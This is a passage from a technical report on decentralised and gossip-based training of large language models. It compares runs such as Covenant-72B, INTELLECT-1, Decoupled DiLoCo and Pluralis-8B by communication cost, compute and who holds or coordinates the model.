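Each configuration ran only once, but repeated GASLoC runs with 16 replicas had a standard deviation of at most 0.011. The 0.14 gap between SPICE and GASLoC at 128 replicas is therefore very unlikely to be chance. SPICE kept its quality because the number of peers grew with the number of replicas. With only four peers, it did worse than GASLoC in large groups.

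SPICE's total traffic is still high. At 128 replicas, a node sends 3.125% of the weights to each of 64 peers after every step, which adds up to two full models, not counting the positions. GASLoC with two peers and 30 local steps sends the same amount once every 30 steps. SPICE therefore seems better suited to links between data centres than to home connections.

The largest SPICE run trained a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the weights. About 1.3 billion of the model's 7 billion weights were active for any one token. Each of the 8 replicas sent 6.25% of the weights to four peers. After 26 billion tokens the loss was 2.368, compared with 2.367 for GASLoC with two peers and 2.362 for full synchronisation. SPICE thus nearly matched GASLoC while sending an eighth as many weights. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a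 text, the model scored 52.4%, compared with 52.7% for full synchronisation.

Cagnasso and colleagues measured the quality of SPICE models in a simulator that can run many replicas on a few GPUs, so the results for 128 replicas did not come from 128 machines. They measured speed separately, on eight GPUs in one machine with artificial limits on the connections. At one gigabit per second, training the 551-million-weight model took 26 hours with four-peer SPICE, 70 hours with full synchronisation and 94 hours with two-peer GASLoC. GASLoC was the slowest because each node sent two whole models per step, while each node in an eight-node ring all-reduce sends the equivalent of 1.75.

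In another test they slowed the connections between two groups of replicas to 100 megabits per second for five minutes. Full synchronisation failed to complete most of its updates during that time, while SPICE kept about two thirds of its normal speed. When nodes waited for messages only until a fixed deadline, SPICE kept 86% of its normal speed, and an average of 2.5 of the four requested contributions arrived in time.

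### A shared schedule and a final average

None of the pairwise methods needs an aggregator during training, but GASLoC and SPICE need coordination. Both choose peers by shuffling a list of all the nodes. If the shuffled order of eight nodes is 3, 7, 1, 5, 8, 2, 6, 4 and each node has one peer, node 3 exchanges with node 7, node 1 with node 5, and so on. If each node has two peers, it exchanges with the nodes on either side of it in the list, and the first node exchanges with the last. The nodes reshuffle the list for every round.

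All the nodes have to use the same order, or node 3 might try to reach node 7 while node 7 waits for node 2. In SPICE, each node works out the order from a shared random seed and the round number, so no server has to announce it. But the nodes must agree on the seed, the round number and the list of participants. The list never changed in the experiments, but in an open run someone or something would have to update it whenever a node joined or left. Anyone with the list and the seed could also work out in advance which nodes will exchange weights in any round, which would be useful to an overseer observing the run.

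Gossip can work without a shared schedule. In the coin-flip scheme of Boyd and colleagues, nodes find partners without one, though some sit out each round. A developer who wanted to avoid keeping a common list could use such a scheme, but mixing would be slower.

Training by gossip also leaves the replicas slightly different from one another. The published algorithms for GASLoC, SPICE and Factored Gossip DiLoCo all define their output as the average of the replicas. To compute it, either one machine collects every replica or all the nodes take part in an all-reduce. A run that had no aggregator for months may therefore have one at the end, and that machine would hold the finished model. The nodes could instead stop training and gossip for about twenty more rounds, which would bring all the replicas very close to the average.

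Kolehmainen and colleagues rely on the falling learning rate to bring NoLoCo's replicas together. Their schedule lowers the rate tenfold by the end of training, which should leave the replicas much closer together but not identical.

### The distance to the largest models

Training the 6.8-billion-weight NoLoCo model on 50 billion tokens took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, counting six FLOP per weight per token. The longest runs of Factored Gossip DiLoCo used about 3 × 10²⁰, and the mixture-of-experts run used about 2 × 10²⁰, counting only active weights. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3 405B, which it released in 2024, or about 19,000 times as much as the NoLoCo run.

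Memory is a further obstacle. With AdamW, each full copy of a 405-billion-weight model takes up nearly five terabytes in training, or the memory of about 60 large data-centre GPUs. Each participant in a full-copy gossip run at this scale would therefore need a cluster rather than a home computer. Smaller participants would have to split the model between them, as volunteers have done in public runs. Of the methods described here, only NoLoCo has been tested with a split model.

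Dividing Meta's 16,384 GPUs into nodes of 60 would give about 270 replicas. The perplexity and loss figures for gossip-trained models with over a billion weights come from runs with at most 16 replicas. Quality fell as replicas were added in nearly all of these experiments, and the effect of model size is unclear. With 16 replicas and four stages, going from 1.3 billion weights to 6.8 billion cut NoLoCo's shortfall against full synchronisation from 22% to 6% on C4, but raised it from 7% to 9% on the Reddit posts. It is therefore hard to predict what would happen if both the number of replicas and the model size grew.

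The experiments also had much better conditions than an internet run would. The NoLoCo and GASLoC training runs used GPUs with fast data-centre connections, and slow links were only simulated or imposed artificially. All the participants were honest. Developers have trained larger models over the internet, including Covenant-72B with 72 billion weights, but that run did not use gossip.

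## How the largest internet training runs average their updates

Covenant-72B appears to be the largest full-copy run completed over the public internet. About 17 participants at a time trained a model with 72 billion weights, and at least 70 took part at some point before the organisers announced the result in March 2026. After every round they all held the same weights, which never happens with gossip while a model is still learning.

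The participants computed the average themselves, but one of them chose whose updates went into it. Other large runs divide the work differently. For each one, an overseer would want to know who computes the average, who holds a complete copy, who admits participants and where the checkpoints are, which are saved copies of the weights from which a node can start or resume training.

### Covenant-72B: everyone averages the same files

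Each participant, or peer, trained a full copy of the model on at least eight B200s, which are large data-centre GPUs. As Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues report in *Covenant-72B* (2026), a peer took 30 local steps in a 20-minute window and then subtracted its new weights from its old ones. DiLoCo averages this same difference. At four bytes per weight, the difference would take up 288 gigabytes, so the run used SparseLoCo, an optimizer that compresses it in three stages.

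1. The peer adds whatever it left unsent in earlier rounds, multiplied by 0.95.
2. It divides the result into blocks of 4,096 numbers and keeps only the 64 largest in each block, ignoring signs.
3. It rounds each of these to two bits and adds 12 bits for the number's position in the block.

A block then takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072, a 146-fold reduction, and the whole update shrinks to about two gigabytes. The first step is error feedback, as in SPICE. If a weight moves by the same small amount every round, its unsent total can grow to 20 times that amount, so it will probably rank among the largest 64 eventually.

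Each peer uploads its compressed update to its own online folder at Cloudflare, a cloud company. All peers then download the same selection of at most 20 updates, and each computes

θ ← θ − α · (Δ₁ + … + Δ_R) / R,

where θ stands for the shared weights, R is the number of selected updates and α was 1 for most of the run. Before averaging, the peers rescale the updates so that an unusually large one cannot dominate. They all start from the same θ and use the same files, so they all arrive at the same new weights.

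Lidin and colleagues report that communication took 70 seconds per round on connections of 500 megabits per second down and 110 up, which left peers computing 94.5% of the time. A whole peer must have had a faster connection than this, because downloading 19 updates of two gigabytes each would take ten minutes at that speed. The numbers roughly fit if the limit applied to each of a peer's eight GPUs separately, in which case a peer needed about four gigabits per second.

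The finished model, Covenant-72B, scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6% but beat Covenant-72B on several other tests. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, writes that people would have been pleased to use Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but that it is a bit old-fashioned in 2026.

### The validator as gatekeeper

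Anyone with the hardware could join by registering on Bittensor, a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain together) that pays contributors in cryptocurrency. A peer could therefore try to get paid for submitting noise or a copy of someone else's update. A scoring system called Gauntlet is meant to prevent this. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* and first used it to train a model with 1.2 billion weights. Gauntlet relies on validators, participants who stake cryptocurrency that they can lose if they cheat.

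To test an update Δ, a validator applies a small multiple of it to the current weights and measures how much the loss falls:

LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D).

D is a random sample of training text, and β sets the size of the trial step. These scores fluctuate a lot from round to round. Each test also takes time, and in the earlier run validators could test only about five peers per round. Gauntlet therefore uses the scores only to rank peers tested in the same round, and builds a long-term rating from many such rankings.

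A copied update would also lower the loss, so Gauntlet needs a second test to catch copying. Every peer must train on its own assigned portion of the text. The validator checks whether the update lowers the loss more on that portion than on random text, and records +1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't. The running average of these results stays above zero for a peer that trained on its assigned text and close to zero for one that copied. A peer's final score is its rating multiplied by this average.

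All peers also undergo quick checks. Each time a peer submits late, sends a malformed update or has drifted too far from the validator's weights, its running average shrinks by a quarter. Five failures in a row leave it with less than a quarter of its score.

The scores determine both who gets paid and whose updates enter the model. On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round of Covenant-72B, and 16.9 of those updates went into the model. Registration was open but the updates were filtered, so the description of the run in TAO Daily's *Templar (SN3) Completes Pre-Training of Covenant72B* as having "no gatekeeping" is true only of registration. A peer could in principle ignore the validator's list and average a different set of updates, but its weights would then differ from the validator's and it would lose its pay.

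The validator with the largest stake normally also keeps the checkpoints that new peers start from. According to Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report by the organisers, the validator sometimes ran out of memory because the model was so large, and peers then fell out of step with one another. An overseer trying to influence the run could therefore have started with either the leading validator or Cloudflare, whose storage held every update. But both could be replaced, since another validator could take over the scoring and the peers could move to a different storage company. Every peer also already had the full weights.

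### INTELLECT-1: a ring with a membership list

The company Prime Intellect organised an earlier run, INTELLECT-1, which produced a model with 10 billion weights. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) reports that 30 companies and individuals provided GPUs on three continents, with up to 14 nodes active at once. Every node had a full copy of the model. The nodes took 100 local steps, which lasted about 38 minutes, then averaged their changes in a ring all-reduce, sending one byte per number instead of four.

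A ring is only as fast as its slowest link, and link speeds changed unpredictably, so a background process kept measuring them and searching for the order of nodes that made the slowest link as fast as possible. Nodes spent 96% of their time computing when all were in the United States, and 83% when they were spread across continents.

The nodes computed the average themselves, but a small central database kept the list of active nodes. Every node sent it a signal every two seconds, and the software removed any node that stayed silent for six seconds. If a node failed during an all-reduce, the others tried again without it. All the nodes also had to join one private network, which ran on Tailscale, a commercial service. Whoever controlled the database or the private network could have excluded a node or halted the run. Lidin and colleagues classify INTELLECT-1 as whitelisted, meaning that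 participants needed approval.

A new node downloaded the current weights and optimizer state directly from an active node, while the others paused for 30 to 60 minutes. This is epidemic copying on a small scale, and any participant could supply the copy.

Prime Intellect has not followed this with a larger pretraining run of the same kind. According to Epoch AI, Prime Intellect made its next model, INTELLECT-2, by applying reinforcement learning to an existing model with 32 billion weights. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Over 800 nodes took part. Most of the computation went into generating attempts, which requires a recent copy of the model but no averaging. INTELLECT-3 was larger, but Prime Intellect trained it in a centralised setting.

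### Psyche: coordination on a blockchain

Nous Research, another developer of open models, runs a training network called Psyche. Its largest pretraining run there, Consilience, trained a 40-billion-weight model on 1.2 trillion tokens. The model scored 24.2% on MMLU in tests by Lidin and colleagues, no better than guessing.

Hermes 4.3 was a smaller but more successful run. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes how 24 Psyche nodes further trained an existing model with 36 billion weights. Nous Research also trained the same model conventionally for comparison, and the Psyche version did better on a set of tests. Communication took no extra time because it happened while the nodes were computing.

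A program on the Solana blockchain keeps the agreed state of the run, and the nodes exchange their updates separately over a peer-to-peer network. Nous Research calls this exchange a "collective", the engineers' term for an operation that involves all nodes, such as an all-reduce. The peer-to-peer network is therefore probably just how every node's update reaches all the others, rather than a form of gossip averaging.

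Keeping the coordination on a blockchain removes the central database that INTELLECT-1 depended on, so there is no single machine to switch off. It also lets anyone look up the run's transactions on Solana. Nous Research does not say in its announcement who admitted the 24 nodes or where they stored checkpoints. Lidin and colleagues list Consilience as whitelisted.

### Decoupled DiLoCo: a synchroniser that does not wait

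Google spreads out its training for a different reason. In a very large cluster, some chip is nearly always failing, and conventional training stops whenever one does. If each of 1.2 million chips fails once a year on average, a chip fails about every 26 seconds. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), a survey, would call Google's approach organisational decentralisation, because one organisation owns all the machines. The survey contrasts this with community-driven decentralisation, using INTELLECT-1 as its example.

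 The organisational example in *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* is Meta's Llama 3.

In Decoupled DiLoCo each node, or learner, works at its own pace. At every step the synchroniser merges one of the model's 24 fragments, so each fragment is merged once every 24 steps. The synchroniser gives more weight to learners that have processed more text since the last merge. Each learner then replaces its own version of the fragment with the merged one and continues training. The learners' copies of the model are therefore never all identical during training, which makes Decoupled DiLoCo more like gossip than the other runs are.

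*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* includes a test of how long the synchroniser should wait. Eight learners on two generations of chips trained a model with two billion weights.

| When the synchroniser merges | Time spent on useful work | Text tests | Image tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| When all eight learners have reported | 84% | 54.4% | 37.6% |
| As soon as one has reported | 100% | 51.4% | 25.7% |
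| After one has reported and a short grace period | 100% | 55.3% | 37.0% |

The grace period usually gave slower learners enough time to join a merge without any learner having to pause. Without it, most merges included only one learner, and quality fell sharply.

In a simulation with 1.2 million chips, eight learners spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for conventional training that could drop failed chips. Douillard reports that the run across four US regions, using links of two to five gigabits per second, trained a model with 12 billion weights more than 20 times faster than conventional methods would have.

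The synchroniser runs on ordinary processors and is split into as many pieces as there are learners. It is central because all the merging happens there, even though it is not a single computer. Google controls every part of the system, including the checkpoints, which are joint snapshots of the learners and the synchroniser. A learner that returns after a long failure copies its state from another learner.

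| | Who computes the average | Who holds a complete copy | Who admits participants | Where the checkpoints are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | Every peer, from updates that the validator selects | Every peer and the validator | Anyone can register, but the validator selects updates | With the leading validator |
| INTELLECT-1 | All nodes together, in a ring | Every node | Prime Intellect | On the active nodes |
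| Hermes 4.3 | Probably all nodes together | Probably every node | Not announced | Not announced |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | The synchroniser | Every learner and the synchroniser | Google | In Google's own systems |

The developers of Covenant-72B, INTELLECT-1 and Hermes 4.3 have also published the finished weights, so anyone can now download a complete copy.

### How far these runs are from the frontier

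Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the computation used in decentralised training projects had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about twentyfold a year, while the computation used in frontier training was growing about fivefold a year. The largest decentralised runs still used roughly 1,000 times less computation than the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4, and would need about five and a half years to catch up if both trends continued.

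Progress since INTELLECT-1 has been slower than that trend. At six FLOP per weight per token, INTELLECT-1 took 6 × 10²² FLOP in 2024 and Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ some 15 months later. That eightfold increase works out to about fivefold a year, which is no faster than growth at the frontier. Two runs are too few to establish a new trend, and the second figure is approximate because Covenant AI could only estimate how much text its peers processed. The peers sent in updates rather than token counts and were free to speed up their own training.

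Epoch AI also estimated that the network behind Covenant-72B ran at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 300 times slower than a leading data centre such as Microsoft's in Atlanta. That estimate looks about ten times too high, since at that speed the training run would have taken only six days. The batch sizes and round times that Lidin and colleagues give imply about 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, which makes the network nearly 4,000 times slower than the Atlanta site. That site could do the whole run's computation in about half an hour.

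Epoch AI does not consider slow connections the main obstacle. INTELLECT-1 used only two simple ways of saving bandwidth. Stronger compression would allow a model eight times larger, and because larger models also need more text, the run would use 64 times the computation. Adding nodes reduces efficiency, however. Going from one node to eight lowers quality as much as cutting the computation by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern held, 10,000 nodes would need six times as much computation as a centralised run to get the same result. Epoch AI considers this loss of efficiency real but manageable.

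The harder problem is getting enough hardware. Epoch AI uses two precedents to estimate how much a decentralised project could gather. At its peak, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, was fast enough for a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. The equipment behind Bitcoin is worth about $30 billion, enough to build a data centre capable of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. These figures would allow decentralised runs 50 to 5,000 times larger than those of 2025. Epoch AI concludes that rapid growth could last another three to six years but that decentralised runs will not catch up this decade. If they grew twentyfold a year, however, they would use up even the larger margin in less than three years, so either growth would have to slow well before then or projects would have to find hardware on an unprecedented scale.

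No developer appears to have completed a full-copy run over the internet larger than Covenant-72B by December 2026. Macrocosmos has trained a model with more weights, Orion-100B, but split it between participants. Even open projects that use conventional clusters train with far more compute. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a run that uses donated GPUs to train a model with 23 billion active weights on 18 trillion tokens. That comes to about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B.

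The largest companies are also spreading their training across locations, but they use their own sites. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that these limits are pushing the biggest clusters beyond single data centres, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to connect them across regions. Frontier training across many locations is therefore likely to still be run by companies that an overseer already knows.

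### Why none of them uses gossip

All four systems give, or very probably give, every node a full copy, and all keep some form of global average. Each also has a coordinator, whether a validator, a membership database, a blockchain program or a synchroniser. The mathematics of gossip therefore fits them poorly. For example, the spectral gap does not affect how quickly Covenant-72B's peers agree, because they agree completely after every round.

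The small number of nodes is one reason these runs did not use gossip. Communication added less than 6% to the length of a round in Covenant-72B, so even instantaneous communication would have saved little time. Judging by the GASLoC experiments with 16 replicas, gossip would probably have reduced quality by more than the time saved was worth. INTELLECT-1 had more to gain, since its nodes were idle for about a sixth of the time, but better compression has since solved much of that problem.

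The need to screen updates is another reason not to use gossip, at least in runs open to strangers. Gauntlet can test a two-gigabyte update because the validator already has the weights the update applies to. Under gossip, every peer has slightly different weights, so a validator would first have to download the peer's entire model, which for Covenant-72B is 144 gigabytes even at two bytes per weight. The peers could instead protect themselves with robust averaging rules, but each would have to download several whole models in every round.

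The case for gossip gets stronger as runs grow. Every Covenant-72B peer downloads every selected update, so its traffic is proportional to the number of contributors. With 1,000 contributors, each peer would download two terabytes per round, which would take about an hour at four gigabits per second. The organisers avoided this by capping contributors at 20, but additional peers serve only as substitutes. A gossip node's traffic depends on how many partners it has, not on the size of the run. Gossip also copes better with failed connections, as Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues showed in simulations.

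A developer might also choose gossip to avoid needing a validator or a synchroniser, and accept a somewhat worse model. So far, the experiments with more than a hundred replicas have used very small models, so nobody knows how much worse a large model trained with gossip would be.

Gossip would not reduce the memory that each peer needs. With AdamW, a copy of Covenant-72B takes up about 860 gigabytes during training. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* puts the cost of a suitable peer at about $50 an hour and argues that hardly anyone can afford that, however open the registration is. Macrocosmos is promoting a competing design, but the arithmetic supports its point. According to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), the network that trained Covenant-72B now plans a model with a trillion weights. Unless the organisers split that model, each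 peer would need about 12 terabytes of memory, roughly 14 times as much as before.

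## Splitting a model so that no participant holds all of it

A split-model run needs much less memory per participant than a full-copy run, because each node holds only one pipeline stage. Pluralis-8B, which Pluralis Research trained over the internet on its Agora system in 2026, has 8.6 billion weights, but each contributor's stage had about 900 million, which fit on a high-end gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

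A contributor who holds only one stage also cannot use the model alone. Whether anyone else can do so depends on who runs the other nodes and who stores the checkpoints.

### How a batch passes through the stages

Pluralis-8B had seven stages. The first and last contained six layers each, and the other five contained four each. Machines called trainers, which need no GPU and hold no weights, moved the data between stages. Avraham and colleagues describe the following steps for each passage of 4,096 tokens.

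1. A trainer sends the passage to a node with the first stage, which runs its layers and returns the activations.
2. The trainer sends these activations to a node with the second stage, and so on. The node with the last stage computes the loss.
3. The trainer then visits the same nodes in reverse order. It gives each node the input that the node received before, together with the gradient for its output, meaning how much the loss would change if each output number changed slightly.
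4. From these, the node computes two further gradients. It keeps the one for its own weights, and the trainer takes the one for its input to the previous stage.
5. Once the nodes that share a stage have together processed 2,048 passages, each takes an optimizer step with the gradients it has accumulated.

No node needs to see another stage's weights. Suppose a stage multiplies its input by a single weight, 2. An input of 3 gives an output of 6. If the gradient for the output is 0.5, the gradient for the weight is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and the gradient for the input is 0.5 × 2 = 1. The node can calculate both gradients from its own weight and the two numbers it receives, the input and the gradient for the output.

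A passage is in only one stage at a time, so a single trainer would leave six of the seven stages idle. Pluralis ran about 745 trainers at once. Pluralis' *Training Architecture* describes a newer version with no separate trainers, in which nodes send activations directly to a node in the next stage.

The free choice of node at each stage comes from SWARM Parallelism, a method published in 2023. In an ordinary pipeline every node has a fixed successor, so one failure breaks the chain. According to Pluralis' *What is Agora?*, SWARM showed that pipelines can keep working on unreliable and unequal hardware if the routes between stages are random. Snewin reports that in practice, when slow nodes kept joining and leaving, the fast ones had too little to do, because SWARM sent work to new nodes first to measure their speed. Pluralis moved new nodes to the back of the queue. Agora gives each node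 work in proportion to its measured speed and skips nodes that fail.

Gradients have to return through the same nodes that produced the activations, because replicas of a stage differ slightly, so a gradient computed with one replica's weights does not match another's activations. Avraham and colleagues tested this on a model with about a billion weights. Sending gradients back through randomly chosen replicas raised the loss by about 0.4 after 8,000 steps, which makes the perplexity about 50% higher.

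### Compressing the activations

At each boundary between stages, Pluralis-8B produces 5,120 numbers for every token. For a passage of 4,096 tokens, that is 671 megabits, which take 3.4 seconds to send at 200 megabits per second. A typical contributor's node needed about 0.3 seconds to process a passage, so without compression it would have spent nearly all its time waiting.

Pluralis introduced its solution, Subspace Networks, in the 2025 paper *Protocol Models*. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running list of numbers for each token. In a Subspace Network, every layer's output has to be a combination of the same few patterns, about 51 in Pluralis-8B. The sum of these outputs is also a combination of those patterns, so a node only has to send the amount of each pattern in the list.

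Suppose the list has two numbers and the only pattern is (0.6, 0.8). If one layer adds (3, 4) and the next adds (6, 8), the total is (9, 12), which is 15 times the pattern. The node sends 15, and the receiver rebuilds the list exactly.

In Agora, the matrix that produces a layer's output has the form

W = ZUᵀ,

where the columns of U are the patterns, which all stages share, and training adjusts Z. If X is the full set of activations and F is a part that both nodes can look up from the text itself, the sender transmits (X − F)U. The receiver multiplies this by Uᵀ and adds F. For Pluralis-8B the message shrinks a hundredfold, to 6.7 megabits, which take about 0.03 seconds to send.

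The transmission loses nothing, but the restriction limits what the model can learn. An unrestricted model of the same shape would have about 12 billion weights. Snewin reports that Subspace Networks performed about as well as standard models at eight billion weights. Pluralis-8B adds little evidence on this point, because Avraham and colleagues compared it with a centralised run that had the same restriction.

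Larger models should be easier to split in this way. Doubling the length of the list doubles the traffic between stages but roughly quadruples the computation in each layer, so a node of a given speed needs half the bandwidth. In Pluralis-8B, connections faster than the required 200 megabits per second already brought no improvement. Delay mattered more, as the nodes with the longest delays processed about 40% fewer passages than those with the shortest, though this was partly because they tended to have slower GPUs.

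### Averaging within a stage

Replicas of a stage can average only with one another, so a split-model run has a separate averaging process for each stage. If the nodes used gossip, the speed of agreement would depend on the number of replicas per stage rather than the size of the whole run. About 100 nodes took part in Pluralis-8B at a time, but most stages had only about 16 replicas.

Pluralis began with software that used Moshpit SGD, a kind of gossip in which nodes average exactly in small groups and then regroup for further rounds. Snewin found that the repeated rounds took too long and that the method assumed 50 to 100 nodes per stage. With fewer, it often failed to form groups. Pluralis replaced it with Node-0's single-round all-reduce, but that was also fragile, and in the public Node0 run some nodes averaged with only 10% of their peers.

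In Agora, the replicas of a stage average only 5% of their weights every 20 steps. They average a different 5% each time, so each weight is averaged once every 400 steps. With this technique, called sparse parameter averaging (SPARTA), a contributor sends about 180 megabytes per round instead of 3.6 gigabytes. The exchange runs in the background. When the average arrives, the node adds the correction to its current weights, so it keeps the updates it made in the meantime.

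Between averaging rounds, the variance among the replicas of a weight grew linearly with the number of steps, as the simple noise model of decentralised SGD predicts, even though Pluralis used AdamW. The typical distance between a replica and the average was slightly larger than the distance the average itself moved in 500 steps. Avraham and colleagues conclude that averaging more often could help, and the newer version of Agora averages every five steps.

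They also made nodes fail during averaging, using the billion-weight model. Training slowed markedly while fewer than about 85% of the expected nodes completed each round, and recovered once the faulty nodes had gone. An Agora node therefore shuts itself down if it fails in two of three consecutive rounds. A new node receives averages for 400 steps, or about five and a half hours, before it processes any text, because its outdated weights would otherwise set the other nodes back.

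All of Agora's averaging passes through nodes that Pluralis runs. Gossip could remove this dependence, and a failed exchange would then affect only the nodes involved in it. So far only the NoLoCo experiments have combined averaging between random pairs of nodes with a split language model.

### The public runs

| Run | Weights | Tokens | How it ended | Speed compared with a centralised set-up | Operator's share of the compute |
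|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node0-7.5B, September 2025 | 7.5 billion | 36.6 billion | Ended, planned length not given | Not given | Not given |
| Pluralis-8B, May–June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | Ended after 40 days, before its learning-rate schedule was complete | 63% | 92% as the run opened to the public, later about 56% |
| Orion-100B, 2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | Stopped after about two days to save money | 65% while training, about 53% overall | Apparently all |
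| Pluralis-13B, September 2026 | 13 billion | 62.4 billion | Ended, a test of new software | Not given | Not given |

Node0-7.5B attracted the most hardware, with over 1,700 consumer GPUs, but it processed only about five tokens per weight. Pluralis-8B processed 58.

Pluralis-8B, the most substantial of the four, took 3.1 × 10²² FLOP, about half as much as INTELLECT-1. Contributors connected 330 nodes in total, but Pluralis admitted no more than about 60 at once. Nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times. When many contributors left at the same time around step 40,000, the loss rose briefly, then recovered without intervention.

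The efficiency figure compares the tokens per second each system processed per unit of its GPUs' rated speed. By this measure, Agora achieved 63% of what a cluster of H100s, a common data-centre GPU, achieves with a similar model. Its loss stayed close to that of the centralised comparison run but slightly above it, although that comparison covers only 27,000 of the 60,000 steps.

The run reached 500 billion tokens, but Pluralis had set the learning rate to fall over 154,900 steps, enough for 1.3 trillion tokens. When training stopped, the rate was still above 60% of its peak, far higher than at the end of a normal run. Pluralis-8B is good evidence that the system works, but its training was less complete than its token count suggests.

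A Pluralis dashboard showed the company supplying 92% of the compute in May 2026, at about the time the run opened to the public. Pluralis had trained the first 5,000 steps alone before that. It later ran 44 nodes, with 8 in the first stage, 16 in the last and 4 in each stage between. Its nodes in the first and last stages were each rated at about 504 trillion operations per second. If its other 20 nodes were equally fast, Pluralis was then supplying about 56% of the total compute.

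Contributors could have supplied more computers, as 404 of the 612 that asked to join never got in. The number was limited because more replicas in a stage make averaging slower and more likely to fail.

Orion-100B tested a much larger model for a much shorter time. Macrocosmos divided it into 16 stages with three replicas each, on 48 A100 GPUs in five US data centres. A different compression method reduced the activations 64-fold. While training, the system ran at about 65% of the speed of GPUs in one place, but it spent 18% of its time synchronising the replicas, which lowered its overall speed to about 53%.

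The run showed that such a model can start learning over ordinary internet connections, but it processed only about one token for every 90 weights, far too few to produce a useful model. Reaching the 58 tokens per weight used for Pluralis-8B would take the same 48 GPUs more than 20 years.

Macrocosmos appears to have rented all the hardware itself and plans to admit outside contributors later. It waited because an earlier run, which it opened to anyone in June 2025 to train a 15-billion-weight model, collapsed almost immediately from overload and attacks. Agora checks contributors' hardware and software before admitting them, but Pluralis' *Overview* lists defences against hostile participants as future work.

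Nodes in Pluralis-8B found one another through a distributed directory, which became about ten times slower once contributors joined. Pluralis-13B tested a replacement that keeps the list of nodes, their progress and the averaging groups in a central store on Pluralis's own infrastructure. This makes coordination more centralised, although the flow of data has become less so because activations now travel directly between nodes.

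Pluralis wants training to continue, at reduced speed, even if a government revokes its cloud GPU contracts at short notice. The Pluralis-8B run could not have continued, because its first and last stages ran entirely on cloud machines controlled by Pluralis, and the pipeline stops if either stage is missing. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized" and needed specific Pluralis nodes.

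### Splitting the training by experts

Mixture-of-experts models offer another way to divide the work. In these models, each token passes through some layers that all tokens share and through a few of many alternative blocks, called experts. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces SPES, a method in which each node trains the shared layers and only some of the experts.

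At the end of each round, a central server averages the nodes' versions of the shared layers. It copies the new version of each expert without averaging, because only one node has trained that expert. The server then sends the updated model to every node.

SPES saves memory because a node stores gradients and AdamW's running averages only for the weights it trains. Zhang and colleagues trained a model with two billion weights and 16 experts on 16 GPUs connected over the internet. Each GPU needed 35 gigabytes of memory, compared with 55 under DiLoCo, and communication fell by a third. The model performed about as well as centrally trained models that used similar amounts of compute.

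One drawback is that an expert learns only from text its own node processes. To compensate, the server partly merges similar experts early in training.

Every node in SPES stores the whole model, because a token on any node may need any expert, including ones that the node does not train. DiPaCo avoids this because each node needs only the modules on its own path.

### Stages that change together

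Pipeline stages copied at somewhat different times during training normally still fit together, because weights change slowly. To prevent this, Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2025) propose in *Unextractable Protocol Models* that neighbouring stages regularly change their weights in ways that cancel out. The model as a whole behaves as before, but stages copied before a change no longer fit with those copied after it.

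Suppose one stage ends by multiplying by 6 and the next begins by multiplying by 2, so together they multiply by 12. The first node picks a random number, say 3, and multiplies its weight by it, while the second node divides its own weight by the same number. The weights are now 18 and 2/3, and their product is still 12. If the next random number is ½, they become 9 and 4/3. Weights from the same moment always multiply to 12, but the earlier 18 and the later 4/3 multiply to 24.

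In a real model the random number is a matrix T with an inverse. If V is the last weight matrix of one stage and U the first of the next, the nodes replace them with VT and T⁻¹U. The product stays the same because

VT · T⁻¹U = VU.

Both nodes then delete T, and later changes build on earlier ones.

All replicas of a stage have to make the same change before they average again. If one replica had changed its weight from 6 to 18 and another had not, their average would be 12, which fits neither 2 nor 2/3. Gossip would therefore need a shared schedule for these changes, even if the nodes chose their partners freely.

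Long and colleagues tested the method on two models, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, with about 0.5 and 1 billion weights. With 32-bit weights, the perplexity moved by less than 0.01 after 10,000 changes. With less precise numbers, rounding errors build up faster and need extra control. One change every 30 seconds made the models 3% slower to respond to users and required 10% more GPU memory and 0.1% more traffic. In training, the method added 1.6% to the time and less than 1% to the memory.

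The motive for splitting a model is commercial. Large models can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and contributors will not cover such costs if anyone can use the result for free. If the model works only through the network, the network can charge for access and share the revenue with those who trained it. The code and training data can still be public. Pluralis also has investors to satisfy, having raised $7.6 million (Weiss, 2025, *Pluralis raises $7.6 million from prominent investors to take on OpenAI*).

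Avraham and colleagues present the method as an extension of Agora, but do not list it among the techniques used in Pluralis-8B.

### Who actually holds the model

Developers who say that nobody possesses a split model may mean that no contributor holds a complete copy, that the operator does not hold one either, or that no complete copy exists in any one place. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, a storage company might hold a complete copy even if neither the contributors nor the operator did.

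Contributors to Pluralis-8B could join only the five middle stages, so even all of them together lacked the beginning and end of the model. In other runs, limiting each node to one stage gives a weaker assurance, because one person may run several nodes.

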